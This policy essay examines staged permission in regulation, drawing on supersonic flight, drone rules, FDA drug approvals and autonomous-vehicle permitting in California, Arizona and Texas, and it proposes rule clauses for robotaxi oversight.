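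The demonstration came 52 years later, on February 10, 2025, when a jet built by Boom Supersonic flew faster than sound under one of these authorisations, at a height and speed that made the atmosphere bend the shock waves away from the ground. That June the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by December 3, 2025. The FAA published its proposal on July 2, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The proposal would let operators fly at supersonic speed over land once they had shown that the pressure change at the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. The House passed a bill in March that would require a similar change within a year, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*.

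Much of the delay was technological, because in 1973 nobody knew how to build an airliner that was both supersonic and quiet. The ban also removed much of the reason to find out, since a company that succeeded still couldn't have sold supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles. Some of the evidence was also old, since one of the two studies the FAA used to set its limit dates from 1980.

The FAA could have avoided most of this by regulating the boom instead of the speed. It did so in 1978 for supersonic aircraft flying to and from American airports over the sea, which may fly at any speed there as long as no boom reaches the United States. If the 1973 rule had taken the same form, quiet supersonic flight over land would have been legal as soon as somebody managed it. Regulators of driverless vehicles face the same choice. A ban on driverless trucks stays in force until officials repeal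 it, whereas a truck maker can meet a required stopping distance without a rule change.

### Drones

American drone rules also started strict. The FAA's first general rule for commercial drones, in 2016, covered aircraft of up to 55 pounds, flying by day and within the pilot's sight. Flying beyond the pilot's sight required a waiver or an exemption, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). A 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Between 2017 and 2020, the FAA also ran a programme to test more ambitious flights with selected partners.

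FAA approvals for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to inspector general figures reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. By then such flights had become ordinary, but the FAA was still handling them as exceptions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, judged that the 2016 limits suited the low-risk flights of the time but had become a serious obstacle in disasters, when crews may need to inspect dozens of miles.

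Congress's audit agency, the GAO (2023), found that the FAA had no formal process for recording what it learned from the waivers, although learning was one of its goals. For about seven years, the FAA imposed the limits without reliably collecting the evidence that the waivers should have produced, which might have made the limits unnecessary. It has since created a formal process for recording what it learns.

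Congress tried to hurry the FAA with deadlines (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The agency was supposed to propose a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight by September 2024, but did not do so until August 7, 2025. The final rule is due on December 7, 2026, and has been under White House review since July. The FAA also missed the president's deadline of February 1, 2026, for the final rule.

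Bureaucratic slowness only partly explains the delay, which DroneXL (2026), a trade site, traces to a real dispute about which aircraft should give way at low altitude. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. GAO reported in February 2026 that most past waivers relied on drones detecting other aircraft's broadcasts, so the waivers probably produced little evidence about aircraft that don't broadcast and can't easily settle the dispute. A regulator would have the same problem if a driverless fleet that had only driven in dry weather applied to drive in snow.

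### Drugs

Medicine has the best-established system of staged permission. A company usually tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to a few hundred patients, then on several hundred to several thousand more. It needs good results at each stage to move to the next, and it can sell the drug only after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed all the results.

Even several thousand patients can be too few to reveal a rare side effect. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug had protected patients' hearts. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a second trial confirmed the danger.

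Since 1992 the FDA has also approved some drugs for serious conditions early, on indirect evidence such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit later. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those were behind schedule. Some of the 104 approvals were recent, but the companies were already selling the drugs and had little reason to hurry.

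Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was approved through this early route in February 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed approved until April 2023. By then Congress had made such withdrawals quicker and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

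*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) presented a more thorough version called adaptive licensing. The regulator would approve a drug earlier, but conditionally and only for the patients most likely to benefit. It would then track those patients through registries and electronic health records and adjust the licence according to the results. Ordinary approval leaves most patients unobserved once the drug is on sale. The European Medicines Agency piloted a similar idea from 2014 to 2016.

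Driverless vehicles suit this approach better than drugs do, because a fleet can record its own driving continuously. The case of the drug Makena suggests that the hardest step is likely to be the last one, changing the licence against the holder's wishes.

### Are permissions or restrictions harder to undo?

| Early decision | Evidence against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Flight with no boom on the ground, February 2025 | Repeal proposed, July 2026 |
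| Drones beyond sight only by special approval, 2016 | Tens of thousands of approvals a year by 2023 | General rule proposed, August 2025 |
| Approval of Vioxx, 1999 | Trial finding more heart attacks, 2000 | Maker withdrew it, September 2004 |
| Approval of Makena, 2011 | Trial finding no benefit, 2019 | Approval ended, April 2023 |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | FAA forecast of about 15 more fatal crashes, December 2018 | FAA grounded it after a second crash, March 2019 |

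The bad permissions in this table lasted between three months and about four years after the evidence against them appeared. The restrictions lasted longer overall, but it is harder to date when the evidence turned against them. These cases are also famous because something went wrong, and nobody has compared the two kinds of delay across a fair sample of rules.

The cases suggest that the delay depends on who wants the rule to change. The supersonic ban greatly limited what Concorde could earn between 1976 and 2003, NASA notes, but Concorde made the boom that the ban was meant to prevent. When an American company flew without a boom reaching the ground in 2025, the president ordered the repeal within four months. A company with a good ADS under a cap would similarly have results to show, an expensive fleet and every reason to lobby. A company with a bad one would lobby just as hard to keep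 its permission. If so, restrictions that hold back a powerful company would probably be lifted fairly quickly, while bad permissions would last. Restrictions that a powerful company likes are more worrying. New York's cap survived because existing owners gained from it, and a limit on the number of robotaxi operators might survive for the same reason.

How easily a rule can be changed also depends on its legal form. A federal agency that wants to repeal a regulation generally has to follow the same steps as for writing one, and defend the repeal in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA hadn't adequately explained its 1981 decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Licences are easier to change. Federal law generally entitles a licence holder to a warning and a chance to put things right, but the agency can skip both when public safety requires it.

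California can restrict driverless vehicles through permits or regulations. Its DMV could bar Waymo from freeways with an order under its permit powers, but lifting the exclusion of heavy trucks took a new regulation and about three years of sessions and drafts. If the exclusion had been a condition in each company's permit, the DMV could have relaxed it for one careful company without waiting for the rest. NHTSA's new exemptions work roughly this way, since the agency can widen or narrow what Zoox may do without restarting the process.

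A robotaxi fleet is also unusually easy to take off the road, because one company controls every vehicle. This is a reason to start fleets under somewhat looser rules than the drug cases alone would support. The reason is weaker for a family-owned driverless car, since switching off the ADS could leave the family with a car it can't use.

### Rules that plan their own revision

A regulator can try to reduce both delays by committing in advance to review its rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for such a programme. The agency must commit beforehand to re-evaluating the rule from scratch, and someone must systematically gather new evidence for that re-evaluation.

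They then looked for American examples. They collected 32 initiatives for reviewing existing rules from agency reports, lawyers and officials, and only five met both conditions. They excluded more than half of the 32 because they couldn't confirm that the review had happened or that it had changed anything of substance. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. A few other agencies had changed their rules without gathering new evidence, and several, including NHTSA, had gathered evidence without changing their rules. NHTSA had published studies on how well its safety standards worked, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case where a study had led the agency to adjust a standard.

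Air pollution was the most developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. But it completed them, and it tightened some standards and relaxed others. Its early standard for airborne particles counted particles of all sizes together. Research linked the worst effects to the smallest ones, and the agency moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

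Civil aviation revises its rules without a fixed timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to every accident, and its findings prompt changes. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s had failed in flight and critics accused the Federal Aviation Administration of resisting the board's recommendations. By 2010 the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

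In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided on the rule. Where McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it. Agencies gave understandable reasons for their reluctance to review rules. Companies may resist obeying a rule that might soon change, officials fear looking weak, and money spent on old rules isn't available for new ones. The researchers expected companies and campaigners to press for reviews, since both regularly complain about rules, but found that neither did. They guessed that companies would rather have a poor rule than an unpredictable one, and that campaigners expected to be outspent each time a rule was reopened.

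Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, describe slow progress and blame it partly on a mismatch between institutions and goals. Checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning how to write better rules are different jobs, and the body responsible for a review may suit only one of them.

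Administrative procedure also makes it hard to adjust rules gradually. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that American administrative law must change if agencies are to adjust their decisions step by step. Current procedures are designed for an agency that studies a question thoroughly, decides once and defends the decision. An agency that adjusts a rule every year could face a round of comments and a lawsuit each time. But these procedures also let outsiders object, so a faster process would make it easier for a company to get a rule loosened quietly.

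Under the air pollution model, a body outside NHTSA, such as the National Academies, would assess driverless vehicle crash data on a fixed cycle and publish its findings before the agency decided anything. That would suit questions that develop slowly, such as whether human drivers remain the right benchmark. It would be too slow for a fleet that doubles in a year, which needs something closer to the accident investigators' approach.

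The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* points out that changing a rule has costs, because companies have already spent money complying with the old one. A regulator can reduce those costs by announcing early what evidence would change the rule. For example, if a company knows that a cap will be lifted after 10 million miles with ten or fewer serious crashes, it can plan for the change before it puts its first car on the road. Its investors can also work out how a bad year would affect the business.

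## What has happened where permission came in stages, and where it did not?

California makes companies earn permission for driverless vehicles in stages. Arizona and Texas let companies start with almost no approval, and Texas began requiring a permit only recently. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each operated under more than one of these systems. Their histories are fairly good evidence of what officials could do after something went wrong, but weaker evidence of which system is safer.

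### California's three steps

Under the rules that the California DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company first tests its vehicles with a trained driver at the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat. It can deploy them, which means running them outside a testing programme, only after both stages. The public may ride during either stage of testing, but the company can't charge them.

To begin testing in California, a company must have tried its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires it to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The later steps have minimum mileages.

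| Permission sought | Test miles for cars | Test miles for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
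| Wider deployment | 25,000, with or without a driver | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California without a driver |

The credit for miles driven elsewhere matters a lot to a small truck developer. Ten trucks that each cover 1,500 miles a week would need 67 weeks to drive the full million miles, but 13 weeks if the company could count 800,000 miles driven in Texas. To claim the credit, the company has to give the DMV the same reports on its Texas driving that California requires for driving in the state.

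Since 50,000 miles can reveal only common faults, much depends on the DMV's review. At every step the company submits a description of its safety case. Covington points out that before allowing deployment, the DMV must also be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules do not define. A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date, so a company that has one needs to go back to the DMV only if it wants to do something new.

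### How a permit grows

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need new approval. A company must apply before it adds a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model or a different level of automation. It must also apply before it raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, changes the days or hours of service, or drops a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. Each application needs an updated description of the safety case and more test miles.

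For cars, a human can be at the wheel for all 25,000 of those miles, and a hundred test cars could cover the distance in about a day. A company that already runs a driverless service on city streets could therefore open freeways to paying passengers even if it had tested there only with a human at the wheel. Truck developers can't do this, because they must complete 50,000 driverless miles in California.

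The list omits fleet growth and new software versions. A safety case has to include the expected fleet size, but a company with a deployment permit can go from 50 cars to 5,000 on the same streets without asking the DMV. Some harms appear only with a large fleet, as happened in San Francisco when Waymo's cars stopped during the December 2025 power cut.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV can shrink a fleet it has already approved. Since April it has also been able to limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending a deployment permit.

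The DMV can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition likely enough to cause severe injury that officials can't wait to finish investigating. It can also act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information, and it can suspend the affected vehicles at once if their automated driving system is under an open federal recall. A company that receives an immediate order can ask for a hearing within five days. The DMV then has 21 days to hold the hearing, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

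To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no standard for that evidence.

### Cruise

Cruise went through an earlier version of these steps, which required no fixed mileages. It began testing in California with drivers in 2015 and received a permit to test without them in October 2020. In September 2021 the DMV let it deploy at night, at up to 30 miles an hour, in parts of San Francisco. The Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides from June 2022. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The fire department had objected because it had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way.

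A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The DMV had no formal power to order this, but Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a woman at a junction in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

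Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The officials remembered it ending when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that internet problems had probably interfered with the video. They also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on October 13.

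On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a driver at the wheel. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other state. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

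The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise since 2016. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500 in June 2024. In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. On December 10, 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. California had still not restored the driverless permits. GM might have given up anyway, since Cruise was losing so much money, but Cruise had also been off the road for more than a year while Waymo expanded.

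Staged testing was unlikely to find this fault in advance. Cruise's cars had covered roughly five million miles without a driver before the crash, a hundred times the driverless mileage that California now requires. The permits were more useful after the crash, because the DMV could take them away, and losing them hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. But the DMV could act only once it knew what had happened, which took 11 days and another agency's help.

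The 2026 rules only partly close that gap. Companies must now send the DMV the full crash report that they file with NHTSA, but Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. Cars must also carry a recorder that keeps at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, but the dragging happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but it first needs a reason to suspect that the footage shows something relevant.

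### Waymo's freeway service

California regulators cleared Waymo to use freeways in early 2024. Waymo moved more slowly than the state allowed, carrying its own employees on freeways before opening the rides to the public in November 2025.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The DMV, which had held its new powers for less than three weeks, used them to impose restrictions. Waymo halted freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, and the recall filing described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

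Waymo updated its software, and freeway rides began to return at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). About two weeks later, the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo widen its service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and start in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). By November Waymo was also offering freeway rides in Austin, which hadn't been part of the May pause. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Austin among the five areas with freeway service.

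On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past them. One officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order became public only on November 17. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

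The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, so the company can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Its service on city streets has continued. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return to the freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no timetable, and by early December there was no sign that it had lifted the ban.

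### Did California open the freeways too early?

Six days after the Route 101 closure, in which Waymo says nobody was hurt, the DMV sent the company back to the first step on one type of road and left the rest of its service alone. A staged permit should make this kind of limited restriction possible. Three years earlier, the DMV could only have asked the company to cut back or suspended a whole permit.

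But road workers had already been exposed to the same fault for months. Waymo's published safety comparison leaves out freeways, so outsiders had no crash record for judging its freeway service. The new mileage rule probably would not have caught the fault either. If 5% of Waymo's driving in the first half of 2026 was on freeways, or about 4.5 million miles, a dozen incursions would be roughly one per 400,000 freeway miles. A 25,000-mile test would then have had about a 6% chance of encountering one. Track trials of lane closures would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

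The return in July looks like the worse decision. If the dozen incursions were spread evenly over six months of service, they happened about once a fortnight. Even if the new software had been perfect, Waymo would have needed about seven weeks of full service without an incursion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published the evidence behind the return. Waymo could have gathered much of the evidence it needed by driving past as many night-time closures as it could find, with specialists at the wheel. It could have kept the public service off the freeways until it had the results.

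It's hard to tell from the November incidents whether the update helped. Three cars in one closure could count as three failures or as one, since they were presumably running much the same software and met the same cones. A fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake until somebody blocks the road. Human drivers rarely pose this risk, because if one misreads a closure, the next may well see the mistake and avoid it.

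### Arizona and Uber

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles. He signed the executive order on the day Uber announced a research partnership with the University of Arizona. The order created no special permit, and the oversight committee it set up hardly ever met.

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with employees at the wheel. It refused to apply for California's $150 testing permit, arguing that its cars weren't autonomous because a person had to watch them. A camera recorded one running a red light on the first day. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and the next day Uber loaded the cars onto a truck bound for Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

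Uber had been testing around Phoenix since August 2016, according to emails that the Guardian published after the Tempe crash. The governor's staff knew, but there had been no public announcement. The emails also include friendly exchanges between Uber and Ducey's office, including an offer of workspace in San Francisco for the governor's staff. The governor's office denied that any testing had been secret. Ducey had campaigned as an opponent of regulation, so he might have welcomed the cars without any favours. The emails show that Uber had close access to his office, as in Google's dealings with Nevada, but they don't show that Uber got Arizona to drop a safeguard it would otherwise have had.

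On March 1, 2018, Ducey issued a second order allowing vehicles with nobody inside, provided the company first told the state in writing that the vehicles could obey traffic law and stop safely if the system failed. Seventeen days later, one of Uber's cars, which still had a human at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched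 off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the system was driving. Uber was relying on the operator to step in, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and describe how they would manage the risks, and that independent experts review the applications. When the state put its rules into statute in 2021, it still relied on companies' own written statements.

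California's permit would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. Uber had applied for one after all, and had held it for a year by the time of the crash. At the time, the first step mainly required insurance, trained drivers and reports, so an official granting it had no reason to learn about the one-second delay or the change from two people to one.

The public did learn more from California's reports than from Arizona's rules. Waymo had to report how often its test drivers took over in California, which in 2017 was about once every 5,600 miles. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, a figure the public learned only from leaked documents. The companies counted takeovers differently, and the DMV has since dropped the measure because it is a poor one, but the gap was large enough to justify questions.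 The 2026 rules go further and require companies to describe their safety case before the first test drive. A reviewer might ask how a company makes sure that a lone operator is watching the road.

### Texas

A Texas law that took effect in September 2017 let a company run vehicles without a human aboard if the vehicles could obey traffic law, met federal standards, and had insurance and a recording device. No official had to approve them first. The law made the owner of the automated driving system responsible for traffic offences and barred cities from regulating driverless vehicles.

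In September 2023, about 20 Cruise cars blocked a street near the University of Texas in Austin. City officials could complain to Cruise but could not restrict it. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined.

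By then the legislature had changed the law. A bill signed in June 2025 requires a company to get an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or freight commercially without a human driver. The requirement began in 2026, once the department had written its rules. The company certifies that its vehicles meet the conditions and supplies a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, but it does not need test miles or an outside review. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public, much as California's DMV can.

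Several Austin legislators asked Tesla to delay its robotaxi launch until the new law took effect in September. Nobody had the legal power to require a delay, and Tesla opened the service on June 22 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

The table compares how quickly officials acted in the best-known cases.

| Problem | State | Time before officials acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
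| Uber car killed a pedestrian, 2018 | Arizona | 8 days | All of Uber's testing in the state |
| Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, 2023 | California | 22 days | All of Cruise's driverless cars in the state |
| Waymo cars passed school buses, 2025 | Texas | No permit to restrict at the time | Nothing |
| Waymo cars entered a closed freeway, November 2026 | California | 6 days | Waymo's driverless driving on freeways |

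Arizona stopped Uber sooner than California stopped Cruise, so a state doesn't need a permit system to shut down a company after a death. Permits matter more for lesser problems. A governor is unlikely to ban a company because its cars pass school buses, but an official who can restrict hours could have kept the cars off the roads while the buses ran.

### Why the states are hard to compare

California has the strictest permits and probably about two-thirds of Waymo's rides. Lighter rules didn't always bring an earlier start. Cruise began carrying the public without a driver in San Francisco in February 2022 but didn't reach Austin until that December. With trucks, states with lighter rules moved ahead because California excluded heavy vehicles altogether. *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, in the trucking trade publication CCJ, says the state has lost considerable ground to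 Texas and Arizona.

This makes it hard to argue that California's staged permits kept robotaxis out. It doesn't show that strict permits attract companies, because San Francisco and Los Angeles also have many people who can afford taxis, and Waymo's engineers live nearby.

Safety is harder to compare. Waymo runs similar software in every state, and its injury rate differs little from city to city. If its cars crash less in Austin, the cause could be wider roads or fewer pedestrians, and there is little reason to think Texas law has much to do with it.

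The companies also chose where to operate. Uber took its cars to Arizona after a dispute with California's DMV. If careless companies prefer lenient states, those states will have more crashes even if their laws make no difference. But Waymo, which has the best record in the industry, also opened its first public driverless service in Arizona. With so few companies, the comparison depends heavily on which ones operated in each state.

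A single death is also weak evidence about a state's rules. It suggests that Uber's testing was unusually dangerous, because its cars had driven perhaps three million miles by March 2018, and average drivers would have had about a 3% chance of killing anyone over that distance. But Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh and, with a permit, in California, and the crash might have happened in either place.

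Each state's rules also affect the others. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost their freeway rides too. If California's order prevents a crash in Phoenix, Arizona's record will look better in the state comparison. California has also benefited from driving in other states. Waymo's early driving in Arizona produced safety evidence that California could use, and truck developers can now count miles from Texas toward a California permit. Californians gained some of this knowledge without taking the same risk as people in Tempe and Dallas, who shared the road with these vehicles earlier.

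Incidents are also easier to find in California. Companies testing there must send the DMV monthly reports of system failures and stranded vehicles, in addition to the crash reports that NHTSA requires everywhere. Arizona and Texas do not require these monthly reports, so a count of reported incidents would make California look worse even if its roads were safer.

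## What should the text of the rule contain?

The histories of Uber, Cruise and Waymo show gaps in particular rules, though they can't show which state chose best. California sets no limit on how many cars a company can run once it has a deployment permit. Its exclusion of heavy trucks had no end date, and Cruise paid only a small fine for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports. Ten short clauses could close most of these gaps. The numbers in them are illustrations, and an agency would need to set its own. Each clause has a weak point that a company, a competitor or an over-careful official could exploit.

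### Which vehicles the rule covers

> 1. This rule covers any vehicle that keeps driving itself in traffic for more than a minute while nobody aboard watches the road. The agency determines whether a vehicle is covered by testing it.

In 2016, Uber argued that it didn't need California's permit because a person had to watch its cars. That argument would have failed under this clause, because the cars kept driving when the person looked away. An ordinary car with driver assistance would stay outside the rule as long as it detected a distracted driver and stopped assisting, which would give carmakers a reason to build attention monitors that work.

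The California DMV has moved partly in this direction. When it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, it can now rely on the maker's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage.

A company might try to escape the clause by fitting its prototypes with a weak monitor, such as one that a weight on the steering wheel can fool. The inspector should therefore test the monitor the way a careless customer would use it. A carmaker with no hands-free system to sell has the opposite interest, and could lobby to cut the minute to ten seconds. Millions of family cars would then need a permit meant for robotaxis, and the agency would receive more applications than it could handle.

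### Stages, and the numbers for moving between them

> 2. A company starts with at most 100 driverless vehicles on one city's streets, may then run up to 1,000, and after that has no limit. It qualifies separately for each new setting, such as freeways or snow.

> 3. A company moves up when its crash record and track test results meet thresholds that the agency published beforehand. It moves down when an event on a published list happens, such as two entries into closed lanes within 30 days.

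The cap has to allow enough cars to produce evidence. A hundred cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week cover two million miles in 20 weeks and five million in 50. On the streets Waymo serves, average human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes in two million miles and 19 in five million. If the agency let a company move up after at most two injury crashes in two million miles, or at most 11 in five million, a fleet no better than human drivers would pass at least one of the two tests less than 6% of the time.

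A fleet as safe as Waymo's would probably pass at two million miles. A fleet that only halves the human injury rate would have a 27% chance of passing at two million miles and a 76% chance at five million, so the longer test matters to a reasonably safe newcomer. If a rival persuaded the agency to start companies at 20 cars instead of 100, the longer test would take almost five years.

Companies could get around the cap by creating subsidiaries with 100 cars each, so the agency should count every vehicle that runs the same software, whoever owns it. California's DMV, by contrast, took "affiliates" out of two of its grounds for suspending a testing permit after companies complained that it was unclear who had to comply. A company could also collect its miles on empty streets at three in the morning, so the human benchmark must come from the same streets at the same hours.

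Only events that the vehicle caused should count toward moving down, because outsiders could otherwise sabotage a company. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a taxi association could do the same to a competitor. The thresholds also have to rise with fleet size, because two closed-lane entries a month would be a bad record for 50 cars and a fairly good one for 4,000. A new type of event should count only from the day the agency publishes it, so that a cautious official cannot defeat the clause by adding events to the list after they happen.

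### Sanctions that fit the failure

> 4. After a failure, the agency restricts the company only in the setting where its vehicles failed. It can go further if the same fault could appear elsewhere or if the company hid it.

An official who can only shut down a whole company will hesitate over a moderate problem and overreact to a frightening one. The rule could let the official suspend the cars only in the setting where the problem occurred, but that setting is hard to define. After cars drive into closed freeway lanes, the company will want a narrow description, such as night-time roadworks on one route, while its competitors will say the software can't be trusted anywhere. Both could be wrong. City streets also have cones and closed lanes, at lower speeds, so the scope of the suspension should depend on whether the cars misread those too.

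The agency should keep the restriction limited to freeways while an assessor checks recordings of the cars passing roadworks in the city. The company should have to hand over those recordings within days, because otherwise it could protect its city service by delaying.

### A deadline for decisions

> 5. The agency decides each application within 60 days, and may take 30 more if it publishes the reason. If it misses the deadline, the company can ask a court to order a decision, but the application is never automatically approved.

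A deadline protects companies from officials who find it safer never to answer, but it may also make those officials careless. The best evidence on this comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of 12 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. It had to meet them for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

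In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the agency's most serious label warning. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the findings within months.

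Using a longer run of data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) showed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that drug approvals pile up before deadlines. Among urgent drugs still awaiting a decision, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before 1992. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the FDA was hurrying the last stage of review, when it settles the warnings on the label.

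Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the 2008 criticism with a third author, so the dispute is partly between the FDA's defenders and its critics.

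A separate group's results fell between those of the two sides. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and counted 123 later safety events. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of the others. Only three of the events were withdrawals, which suggests that the very large ratios in the earlier papers rest on few cases. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem. The drugs still waiting as a deadline approaches may be the ones that gave reviewers doubts, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed.

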